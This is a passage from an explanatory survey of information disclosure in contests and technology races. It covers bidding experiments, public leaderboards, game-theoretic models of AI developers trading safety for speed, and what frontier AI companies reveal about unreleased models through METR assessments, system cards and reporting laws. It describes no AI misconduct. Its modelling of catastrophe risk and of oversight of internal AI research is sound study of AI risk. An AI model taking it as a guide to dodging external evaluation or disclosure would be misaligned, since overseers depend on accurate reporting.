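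The totals matched even though the students did not bid as the theory predicts. When players learned only whether a bid had reached a cutoff, nearly 40% of first bids were neither zero nor exactly the cutoff, so players paid for early bids that gained them nothing. The regression for the exact-amount policy also implies that leaders kept spending when they could have stopped. When one player has bid half the prize and the other has bid nothing, the theory predicts that each will bid nothing more half the time. The estimated rates were about 48% for followers and 15% for leaders.

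The students also seemed reluctant to abandon money they had already spent. Among followers with the same gap to close, those who had bid one dirham more in the first round bid about half a dirham more in the second. In theory, the first-round bid should have made no difference. If companies behave the same way, followers that have already invested heavily will be harder to discourage than the models predict.

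The irrelevance result doesn't hold for contests in which entrants act one after another. Hinnosaar (2018) showed that letting later entrants see earlier entrants' efforts increases total effort in such contests. *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (Hinnosaar, 2019) gives an example in which three entrants compete for a prize of 1, and each entrant's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Total effort is 0.667 if no entrant sees another's effort, 0.75 if the other two see only the first entrant's effort, and 0.789 if each entrant sees all earlier efforts.

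In Hinnosaar's contest, an early entrant works harder when later entrants can see its effort, because seeing it discourages them. They cut back by less than the early entrant adds, so total effort rises. It has room to rise because entrants who can't see each other's effort spend less than the full value of the prize. In Goel and colleagues' auction, entrants already spend the full value without feedback, so feedback can't increase their spending. Hinnosaar's entrants would prefer secrecy, since every disclosure reduces their profit.

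A similar result holds for the number of finalists. *When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a contest in which a sponsor ranks everyone who registers by ability, admits the best, and announces the score they had to beat. The study was motivated by the large increase in entrants per contest on platforms such as Kaggle since AI models began writing code and text. If costs rise in proportion to performance, the finalists' total performance is the same however many the sponsor admits. But the best single performance is highest with only two finalists, and is a third higher than with no shortlist.

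The gain of a third is easiest to see when many people register, so that the best are almost equally able. The finalists then put in effort worth the whole prize between them on average. The best performance is worth an average of 67% of the prize with two finalists, 60% with three, 53% with ten, and 50% with a very large number. A sponsor that needs one excellent entry should therefore prefer a final with few contestants, while one that values every entry has no reason to care how many there are. The sponsor must be able to judge ability before the contest starts.

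### Public leaderboards

In many contests, entrants can try repeatedly and submit their best attempt, so a leaderboard shows them what they have to beat. *Information disclosure in dynamic research contests* (Chen, Chen and Knyazev, 2022) compares ways of disclosing submissions when each entrant searches privately and the best submission wins the whole prize. If the sponsor can choose the size of the prize, revealing each submission immediately achieves the research plan that the sponsor would choose if it controlled the entrants. When the contest has no fixed end, immediate disclosure is the best policy.

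A fixed deadline can reverse this. Suppose two entrants each have a score drawn at random between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. Each can pay \$1 for one more attempt, which produces another random score, and keep the better of the two. The entrant with the higher final score wins \$10.

If scores are hidden, an entrant tries again when its own score is below about 65. If they are public, the follower tries again unless the leader's score is above 90, and the leader tries again only if its own score is below about 55. The leaderboard encourages some followers with good scores to continue, but it also leads leaders to stop at lower scores and discourages followers whose rival has an excellent score. Together, entrants make 1.12 further attempts on average if scores are public and 1.30 if they are hidden. The average winning score is 78.4 with the leaderboard and 79.0 without it.

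The leaderboard therefore cuts the number of attempts by 14% but hardly lowers the winning score, because most of the attempts it removes would not have raised that score. A sponsor that pays nothing for attempts would slightly prefer to hide the scores here.

Goel and colleagues note that two recent studies of public leaderboards had contrasting results. Lemus and Marshall (2021), in *Dynamic tournament design*, used data from Kaggle contests and a randomised trial, and found that a leaderboard increased the number and quality of submissions on average. Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2025), in *Public leaderboard feedback in sampling competition*, ran a laboratory contest much like the example above, with repeated random draws and a fixed deadline. Their results largely matched the theoretical prediction that a leaderboard leads to fewer draws and a lower winning value.

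The two studies probably disagree because entrants learn different things from a leaderboard in each setting. In the laboratory, players know the range of possible scores and everyone has the same chances, so they learn only that they are behind when they see a rival's high score. On Kaggle, entrants don't know at the start how accurate a prediction can be. A high score shows that a better method exists, which can encourage others to look for it, much as a rival's breakthrough does when researchers doubt that a project is feasible. Entrants also differ in skill and may learn from their own position whether they have a chance of winning. In Ederer's model, such information can raise output even though it discourages some entrants.

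The studies also had different aims. Hudja and colleagues chose laboratory conditions under which theory predicts that a leaderboard will do harm, and showed that it can. Lemus and Marshall estimated the average effect across real contests, some of which may have had similar conditions. A sponsor whose entrants already know what a good result looks like should give more weight to the laboratory finding.

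Feedback can also tell entrants how to improve, an effect that none of the theoretical models in this section includes. Gross (*Performance Feedback in Competitive Product Development*, 2017) studied 122 commercial logo design contests in which sponsors could rate designs during the contest. Ratings reduced participation but made later designs better. Gross estimated the designers' costs, simulated contests with different feedback policies, and concluded that feedback increased the number of high-quality designs overall.

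A logo designer can't easily guess a client's taste, so a rating is very useful to one who intends to submit again. Ratings matter less where entrants can measure their own results, as engineers can when they test a machine's speed. A sponsor might keep the benefit of ratings and avoid some of the discouragement by commenting privately on each entrant's work without showing how the others are doing. But Aoyagi points out that private feedback is harder to analyse, because entrants that know different things may no longer work equally hard.

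## Races in which speed costs safety

In most of the races discussed so far, the worst outcome for a firm was losing. A dangerous technology makes a worse one possible, because a competitor can go faster by skipping tests and safeguards, and this may cause an accident that harms everyone, including its rivals. Competitors therefore also choose how careful to be, and that choice depends partly on what they know about each other.

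### Capability minus precaution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a simple model of the choice between speed and safety. The model was designed for a race to build the first very powerful AI, but it fits any race in which being first brings a large advantage.

Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, which it cannot change, and chooses a level of precaution $s$ between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest score, $c - s$, wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

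A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, $1-e$ if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here $e$ is the enmity between the teams. When $e$ is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when $e$ is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $\mu$. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so $\mu$ measures how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. Dropping them all rarely changes who wins when $\mu$ is 10, but nearly always can when $\mu$ is 0.1.

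Armstrong and colleagues worked out the equilibrium for three levels of information. In one, no team knows any team's capability, not even its own. They think this is close to the position of AI researchers, who know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. Suppose every team takes precaution $s$ and one of them lowers it by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But it would have won $1/n$ of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by $\varepsilon$. The gain and the loss balance when

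$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If $\mu$ is at least $en$, cutting corners never pays, and every team takes full precaution.

If each team knows its own capability $x$ but not the others', it chooses

$$s(x) = \frac{x}{1+e(n-1)},$$

up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams are more careful because they will probably win anyway. If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, and its precaution is $\Delta/e$, again up to 1, where $\Delta$ is its lead in capability over the next team.

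### Why more information raises the danger

Suppose two teams, A and B, have an enmity of 1, and $\mu$ is 2. A has a capability of 1.5. B has either 1.3, which makes the race close, or 0.3, which makes it lopsided. A wins in every case, but its precaution depends on what the teams know:

| What the teams know | A's precaution, close race | Chance of disaster | A's precaution, lopsided race | Chance of disaster |
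|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| Their own capability | 0.75 | 25% | 0.75 | 25% |
| Both capabilities | 0.2 | 80% | 1 | 0% |

With an enmity of 1, B has nothing to lose by dropping every precaution, which gives it a score of 1.3 in the close race. A anticipates this and cuts its own precaution to 0.2 to match B's score, which is enough because A wins ties in the model. With an enmity of 0.5, B would stop cutting at half of A's level, because winning at that point would be worth no more to B than letting A win. A could then keep its precaution at 0.4.

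Knowing both capabilities makes the close race much more dangerous and the lopsided one safe. Across all the races these two teams could face, the chance of disaster is 0% if they know neither capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if they know both.

The difference between 33% and 42% is less general than it looks, because it depends on precaution having an upper limit. A's precaution equals its lead when it knows both capabilities, and half its own capability when it knows only that. B is equally likely to be anywhere below A, so A's lead is on average half its capability, and without the limit the two cases would be equally dangerous. But a team cannot be more than fully careful, so a lead of 1.8 makes A no safer than a lead of 1, while a small lead still makes it very reckless. Revealing capabilities makes half of these races safer and half more dangerous, and the added danger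 outweighs the added safety.

The formulas give these chances of disaster in other cases:

| Teams | Enmity | $\mu$ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

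The race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Whether it is safer for teams to know every team's capability or only their own can vary. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and $\mu$ equal to 1, knowing both capabilities is safer. Halving enmity doubles the precaution of a leader that can see its lead, but raises the precaution of a team that knows only its own capability by a third.

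When capability matters a great deal, private information is much safer than public information. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, so a disaster requires every team to be weak, which becomes very unlikely as $\mu$ grows. If all capabilities are known, a disaster requires only that the top two teams are close. Adding teams can make the race slightly safer with private information, as in the fall from 5% to 4%, because every added team must also be weak for a disaster to happen. In the other two cases, adding teams always increases the danger.

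*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the usual expectation that more competitors make a race riskier. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the pool towards speed and raises the risk. In a large enough market, the model's firms race even though artificial general intelligence, the goal of the race, has negative expected value for them.

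### When a small lead does not settle the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score wins for certain. Two teams that know they are level can therefore turn an even chance into a sure win by being very slightly less careful, and each has this temptation until no precaution remains. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, argue that real research involves too much luck for this. In their version, two states compete, and a state whose score is higher by $d$ wins with probability

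$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-md)}.$$

They call $m$ the decisiveness of the race. When $m$ is 0, the outcome is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when $m$ is 1, 62% when it is 5, and 99% when it is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' race is the limit in which $m$ is infinite.

Luck quickly restores caution between rivals that know they are level. Solving the model for that position gives a precaution of $2/em$, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, precaution is 0.04 when $m$ is 50 and 0.4 when $m$ is 5, and both states take full precaution when $m$ is 2 or less. The two races between A and B, with both capabilities known, change as follows:

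| Decisiveness | Chance of disaster, close race | Chance of disaster, lopsided race |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 80% | 0% |
| 5 | 58% | 8% |
| 2 | 4% | 7% |

The lopsided race is no longer perfectly safe, because B takes few precautions and sometimes wins by luck. But the close race gains far more safety than the lopsided race loses, and at a decisiveness of 2 the close race is safer.

Revealing capabilities may therefore lead states to compete less if they find they are far apart, or to cut corners to win if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that decisiveness determines which effect is larger. In the case they plot, with $\mu$ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, it is more dangerous for each state to know only its own capability than for all capabilities to be public when decisiveness, $m$, is below about 6, and less dangerous when $m$ is above that. The risk when states don't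 know any capabilities, even their own, is never higher than when each knows only its own.

The switch happens because decisiveness matters most to rivals with equal capability. When two states know they are neck and neck, a slightly larger role for luck sharply reduces what they gain by cutting corners, so they become careful again. A state that sees only its own capability is on average some distance from its rival, so a slightly larger role for luck hardly changes its chances, and it becomes careful again more slowly.

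In the plotted case, the harm from revealing capabilities is also limited. When the race is perfectly decisive, the chance of disaster is again the same whether capabilities are public or private, at 49% for that $\mu$ and enmity by Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. The harm is larger where capability matters more, as in the table for $\mu$ equal to 4.

Decisiveness matters in a similar way in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two countries that can race towards superintelligence or observe a moratorium. Racing is 85% safe in its main case. If losing safely is worth nothing, a country level with its rival gains from racing while the rival observes the moratorium only if that raises its chance of winning from 50% to more than 59%. If losing safely is worth half as much as winning, the chance must exceed 71%. The less certain the technology, the less likely a head start is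 to raise a country's chance that much.

### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with one historical case for each combination of information and distance:

| | Rivals close | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | Intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

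The missile race shows that a competitor that wrongly believes it is behind can act as the model predicts a weak competitor will. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the United States Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had credibly shared its true capabilities. But the Soviet Union was trying to look strong, as a leader does in Kocourek's race, so it had no reason to prove that it was weak.

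Their account of the atomic bomb concerns decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. It then spent heavily to speed up the work, and in 1945 it went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists still worried the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

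These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, since there is only one per combination and each was chosen with its outcome already known. The risk in the missile race was also mostly the danger of a larger arsenal, while the model is about accidents from careless development. The nuclear physicists' growing secrecy had another obvious cause, since their countries were going to war.

### When the loser can cause the disaster

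In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which a losing state runs dangerous tests of its own. They gave the winner's precaution a weight of $\gamma$ in overall safety, with $\gamma$ between one half and 1, and the loser's a weight of $1-\gamma$.

Disaster then becomes more likely at every level of information. A state's caution lowers only its own score, but the state gets only part of the benefit, like a country that cuts its carbon emissions. If neither state knows anything, an equal split multiplies precaution by $1-e/2$, where $e$ is enmity. With $\mu$ at 1.44, enmity at 0.9 and a perfectly decisive race, precaution falls from 0.8 to 0.44.

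The loser is also usually the weaker state, and weaker states tend to be less careful. But a weak state whose carelessness could do harm even if it loses has a reason to take more care. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the reduced incentive is stronger. In a plain-language summary of the paper, they conclude that when losers can cause disasters, policymakers should shift their attention from low-capability to high-capability competitors and give the latter reasons not to skimp on safety, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

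### Followers that gamble

In both of these models, states choose their precautions once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states repeatedly decide whether to use a technology now or wait until they understand it better. Each sees how much the other knows, and knowledge grows over time, partly by chance. The most powerful version a state can build gives it the best chance of winning but carries the highest risk. A state that knows more can use a version of the same power more safely.

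Suppose a follower expects to lose if it waits. If it uses its technology now, it has a 30% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 59% chance of losing. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing minus the enmity. With an enmity of 0.6, using the technology has an expected value of −0.46 and waiting has −0.6, so the follower uses it. With an enmity of 0.2, the values are −0.23 and −0.2, so it waits.

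If the follower caught up, it could use an equally effective version with, say, a 1% risk of disaster, so catching up would make a hostile follower safer. A less hostile follower is harmless while it is behind and takes risks only when it has a real chance. Stafford and colleagues proved a version of this for the least dangerous equilibrium, under certain conditions on the rate of progress and the technology's risks. A gap is more dangerous than a tie if enmity and the chance of success with the less advanced technology are both high enough. Otherwise a tie is at least as dangerous. A follower too far behind to have any chance gives up, which is often the safest situation.

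In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close race is dangerous because a small lead decides who wins. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state can win from behind, so a follower is most likely to take reckless risks when it is behind but not hopelessly so. The last row of the table for A and B is consistent with this, since the lopsided race there is the more dangerous one.

Safety research can backfire here. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always use their most powerful technology if the chance of a disaster with each use is below about 17%. If the chance is above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which neither state uses that technology, and they use only a safer version even when they are level. Research that lowered the chance from 21% to 16% would make a disaster more likely overall, because the states would become willing to use the technology. Research that lowered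 the chance to nearly zero would make one less likely.

### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

Information about rivals' progress can also let competitors hold each other to a slower pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of that research. Each firm keeps to the pace of safety research as long as it sees the other doing so, and races permanently once it sees that the other has sped up. This restraint weakens if a new model stays hidden for a while before the firm deploys it.

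To see how much delay the arrangement can survive, suppose that a firm at full speed raises its own profit at a rate of 40% a year and lowers its rival's at 20%. Firms discount the future at 30% a year, and safety research advances at half of full speed. While the leading firm is ahead of safety, disaster strikes at a constant hazard rate. Solving the model gives the longest delay at which neither firm gains by cheating:

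| Hazard rate of disaster, per year | Longest delay before a new model becomes visible |
|---|---|
| 0.10 or less | None: firms race even with no delay |
| 0.11 | 6 months |
| 0.12 | 13 months |
| 0.15 | 3.1 years |
| 0.20 or more | Any delay |

Transparency matters most at intermediate levels of danger. If the danger is small, firms prefer to race even when they can see everything, and if it is very large, each prefers the safe pace regardless of what it can see. Racing remains an equilibrium whatever the delay, so a short delay makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

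Faster information can also undermine restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can stop permanently, but each fears that its rival is a type that never stops. Suppose disaster strikes on average after a year of racing, and each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average, an agreement to stop on the same day can hold. If it arrives sooner, the agreement collapses because each firm does better to keep racing until it sees that the other has stopped. Once the average delay falls below about seven months, a firm has reason to stop first, because a rational rival will soon see it and follow. Between seven and 28 months, every equilibrium ends in disaster. These limits would be different if the firms trusted each other more or faced less danger.

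### What the authors recommend

The advice about information differs from model to model, and so do the authors' own cautions:

| Authors | Advice about information | Their cautions |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Encourage sharing where capability matters little and enmity is low, and otherwise encourage teams to keep their knowledge to themselves | Outsiders have little influence over what teams know, and secrecy makes trust harder to build |
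| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Make capabilities public early on, when progress is uncertain, and keep them private in the final stages | Nobody should rely too much on any one model, including theirs, which takes what states know as given |
| Stafford and colleagues | Sometimes wait to share safety research until it makes the technology much safer | Safety research is often helpful, and reducing enmity may work better than widening or narrowing a gap |
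| Fudenberg and Koh | Commit to revealing internal progress before deployment, for example through outside evaluators who work inside the company | Faster detection can destroy cooperation when trust is limited |

Armstrong and colleagues also suggest merging teams, building trust between them, and steering research towards methods where cutting corners gains little. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can be dangerous, because states that believe a small lead will be decisive take fewer precautions. They also see a case for sharing technology with a weak follower that agrees to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses such a pact and finds that when the rewards are high, it can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and follower.

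These models differ most in their predictions for rivals that are level and know it. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race choose their precautions once, and knowing that they are level makes them reckless. In Fudenberg and Koh's race over time, level firms that can watch each other are best placed to hold back, because each can punish the other for speeding up. Companies that expect the next AI model to settle the race are closer to Armstrong and colleagues' teams, and openness about capabilities could make them less careful. Companies that expect to release models for years have time to respond to what they see, so openness is more likely to help.

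## What AI companies can see of each other's unreleased models

Companies that build the most capable AI models are in a research race of sorts, and they do much of their work out of each other's sight. A developer can use an unreleased model internally for months before any outsider tries it. In early 2026 Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google and Meta each let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examine the best models they had for internal use. METR published its findings in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* but avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so even this exercise did not show them who was ahead.

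### How long a model stays hidden

Companies rarely publish the date on which they finish a model or start using it, so most estimates come from outsiders:

| Model | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | From the end of pretraining, the long first phase of training, to release | About 7 months |
| o1 (OpenAI) | From the first known work on it to release | About 10 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | From training to release | 2 to 5 months, or 6 to 9 |
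| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | From first internal use to published test results | 1 month |

Buck's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* gives the figures for GPT-4, o1 and Mythos. The Sonnet figures are based on a January 2025 remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the model had been trained 9 to 12 months earlier. Two versions had been released, about seven and three months before the remark, and it is unclear which one Amodei meant.

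The periods start and end at different events, and the two longest date from 2022 to 2024. Buck, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks competition has shortened the delays since then. OpenAI had a large lead when it held GPT-4 back for seven months, and it probably could not wait that long now.

Buck also estimated that a job at a leading AI company would teach him as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Company staff he asked gave similar answers. He guesses that a technical employee's access closes more than half of the gap between what he knows and what the chief executive knows, so the chief executive's knowledge would be equivalent to seeing less than about five months ahead. Buck hears a lot from friends in the industry, but a rival company's managers probably do too.

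A delay of a few months hides more when progress is fast. According to test data in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months. At that pace, a model that is 2.5 months ahead can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long, and one that is 10 months ahead can handle tasks almost six times as long. If progress became twice as fast, a model 2.5 months ahead could handle tasks 2.4 times as long.

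The delays may also grow again. Buck expects that a company would feel less pressure to release anything if its AI sped up its own research and it was confident of its lead. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, and four expected public release. One researcher thought companies would never release their largest models, because rivals could copy them by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. This researcher expected companies to distil the large models themselves and sell the cheaper results.

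Even after a release, competitors may not see the model a company's staff use, because the company may sell customers a smaller related model. *Model access for third parties* adds that a released model may come with safeguards that do not apply to the company's own employees.

### What gets out anyway

Much of what rivals know comes from the developer itself. Companies publish scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and system cards, which describe how a model behaved in safety and capability tests. They also disclose information to investors, as when Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

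Other information leaks through people. Buck often hears gossip about one AI company from friends at another, and some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors. Researchers who change employers also bring a good idea of what worked and what didn't at their old company. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited a group of researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a new laboratory.

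Companies that rely on rumours can be badly wrong about what their rivals know. Buck has heard that OpenAI kept quiet about training models to reason step by step before answering, but wrongly assumed that the other companies already knew about the method. A company that thinks its rivals know it is ahead will expect them to behave quite differently from rivals that don't know.

Outsiders also try to estimate how much computing power went into a model. One guess for Claude Mythos Preview was about $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations, based on what Anthropic's total chip supply would allow. Leaked material suggested that the model belonged to a new tier above Anthropic's largest existing models. But good estimates for individual recent models are scarce, and computing power is a poor guide to the quality of the research that went into using it.

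Rivals can therefore often tell roughly how capable an unreleased model is. They find it much harder to learn how the developer built it.

### Showing a result and keeping the model

Companies sometimes announce what a model can do without releasing it. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a gold-medal score. The company said it did not plan to release a model this good at mathematics for several months. Google announced the same score two days later. Former medallists hired by OpenAI had marked its answers, while the olympiad's own coordinators had marked Google's, so Google's claim was easier for others to trust.

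*The Deferral Trap* recounts how Anthropic published a 244-page system card in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not intend to release to the public because it considered the model dangerous. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave access only to selected technology companies, to let them fix their systems first.

Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release is also good advertising. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* calls this a publicity tactic that OpenAI had already used with GPT-2, though it also cites independent research confirming that the threat had risen. Both explanations can be true, because a company that fears misuse still gains when customers and investors hear how strong its model is.

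In October 2026 an internal Anthropic model produced a proof that refuted two standard assumptions in computer science. One, the 3SUM hypothesis, concerns how fast a computer can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified, strengthened and published the proof. A proof comes close to the kind of disclosure that Kocourek assumes, because any specialist can check it line by line without learning how Anthropic trained the model.

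At the other extreme, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5, 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to reveal and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, called the announcement a rare joint statement.

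Outsiders cannot check the claim as they can check a proof. It is credible because two competitors made it together, the government had referred to the same discoveries three days earlier, and both companies are acting on it at their own expense. They have moved the switch to newer encryption on their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Because the discoveries were separate, the two companies probably duplicated work, as firms do in Kim and Poggi's race when one hides a tool and the other keeps searching for it. But sharing this method widely would have helped attackers. Even the announcement helps them a little, because it shows that a search can succeed. A hostile laboratory that had put the chance of finding such a weakness at 20% can now be nearly certain that one exists, which makes the search worth about five times as much to it. Anthropic and OpenAI evidently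 judged that warning defenders mattered more, and they pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

### How much of its research Anthropic's AI does

The ability to do AI research is the capability most relevant to a race between AI companies, because it could speed up the leader's progress as well as put it ahead. Anthropic has published more about this than its rivals have. According to The Next Web, Claude was writing 80% of the company's code by June 2026. In an internal experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

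In September 2026 Anthropic proposed regular public measures of how much AI research AI does, how well humans oversee its work, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Dunya News' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) adds that AI collaborated on over 90% of the research. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the 26%, which is a reason to treat it as rough.

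METR then looked more closely and found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR could publish its conclusions but not most of the evidence it found most informative. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

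The redactions make sense for a company trying to avoid spillovers. Rivals learn that Anthropic has sped up, which may worry them, but they don't see the details that would help them do the same. But because of the redactions, the public has to rely on METR's word.

Companies also choose how precisely to state a result. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR was allowed to read. That version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low, but said that a speed-up above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97, which a rival could not have distinguished from 1.5 using the public report.

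The factor of 2 mattered because Anthropic had made it the threshold for an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold.

### What the law makes companies report

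Some laws now require reports on internal models. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared them as they stood in January 2026, and Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list the duties in more detail:

| Rules | What companies publish | What only officials receive |
|---|---|---|
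| California's SB 53 | A framework for managing risks, including those from internal use | A summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from internal use; serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | A similar framework | A similar summary every three months; serious incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Little about individual internal models | A report on each model when it goes on the market, including how the company has used it; a safety framework; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |

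Rivals do not see the Californian summaries, which go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or the European reports, which go to the EU's AI Office. They can read a competitor's published framework for managing risks, but they cannot learn from it whether the competitor has a new model or how good that model is. An EU amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, which are separate from these duties on developers of general-purpose models.

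Officials learn little either. Kwon and Casper note that both American state laws require summaries instead of the underlying test data and provide no independent way to verify them. Companies must also consider the risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". In the EU, the detailed report is due only when a model reaches the market, so the main document for a model that never does is the general safety framework. A federal bill introduced in the US in September 2025 would have let officials demand code and the model itself, but they would have had to know which company to ask, and they could have enforced the rules only after an external release.

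The governments are a little like a contest sponsor that hides progress from entrants, although they see less and do not control the prize.

### One prize or a stream of revenue

In most of the race models, the only prize comes at the end. AI companies earn money from each generation of models and spend it on the next, and a company that finishes second with a good model can still sell it. This weakens the discouragement effect and may reverse it.

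In Vickers's two-stage race, suppose that any company that completes the first stage before the race ends collects some revenue, whether it gets there first or second. With the same costs as before and a final prize of 1, solving the race again gives these efforts (Vickers himself put the 0.251 in the top row at 0.250):

| Revenue from the first stage | Effort while neither has a breakthrough | Follower's effort after its rival's breakthrough |
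|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.359 | 0.251 |
| 0.2 | 0.409 | 0.371 |
| 1/3 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 0.5 | 0.489 | 0.530 |

If the first stage earns more than a third of the final prize, a follower works harder when it learns that it is behind, because it wants to collect the first-stage revenue before its rival finishes and ends the race. This happens only if the rival's final success destroys the market for the earlier product. If the product would keep selling, a follower as patient as Vickers's would have no reason to hurry, and its effort would be the same as in the top row. The effect is also weaker if the second company to arrive earns less than the first.

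Which row fits depends on what people at the companies believe about the final stage. The original model applies to those who expect the first AI that can fully automate AI research to give its owner a permanent lead, since they will see today's revenue as negligible. Those who expect competition to continue for decades will put the revenue far above a third. The companies probably employ people with each view.

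### More than one rival

A company with several rivals is less likely to gain by revealing a breakthrough, because there is a greater chance that one of them has its own and will speed up in response. Suppose each rival independently has a 30% chance of already having a comparable unreleased model. An announcement then has a 30% chance of spurring on a single rival, but a 76% chance of spurring on at least one of four. If the announcement does slow some rivals, every company still in the race benefits, while only the announcer is hurt by what it disclosed.

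Kocourek's model also implies that AI companies would hide their breakthroughs. Its firms never reveal one if a lone firm could finish the project within about seven years, and a new generation of AI models takes far less time than that. AI companies nevertheless announce results constantly. They are probably trying mainly to reach customers, investors, governments and the researchers they would like to hire, and accept that rivals will see the announcements too.

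### What rivals can copy

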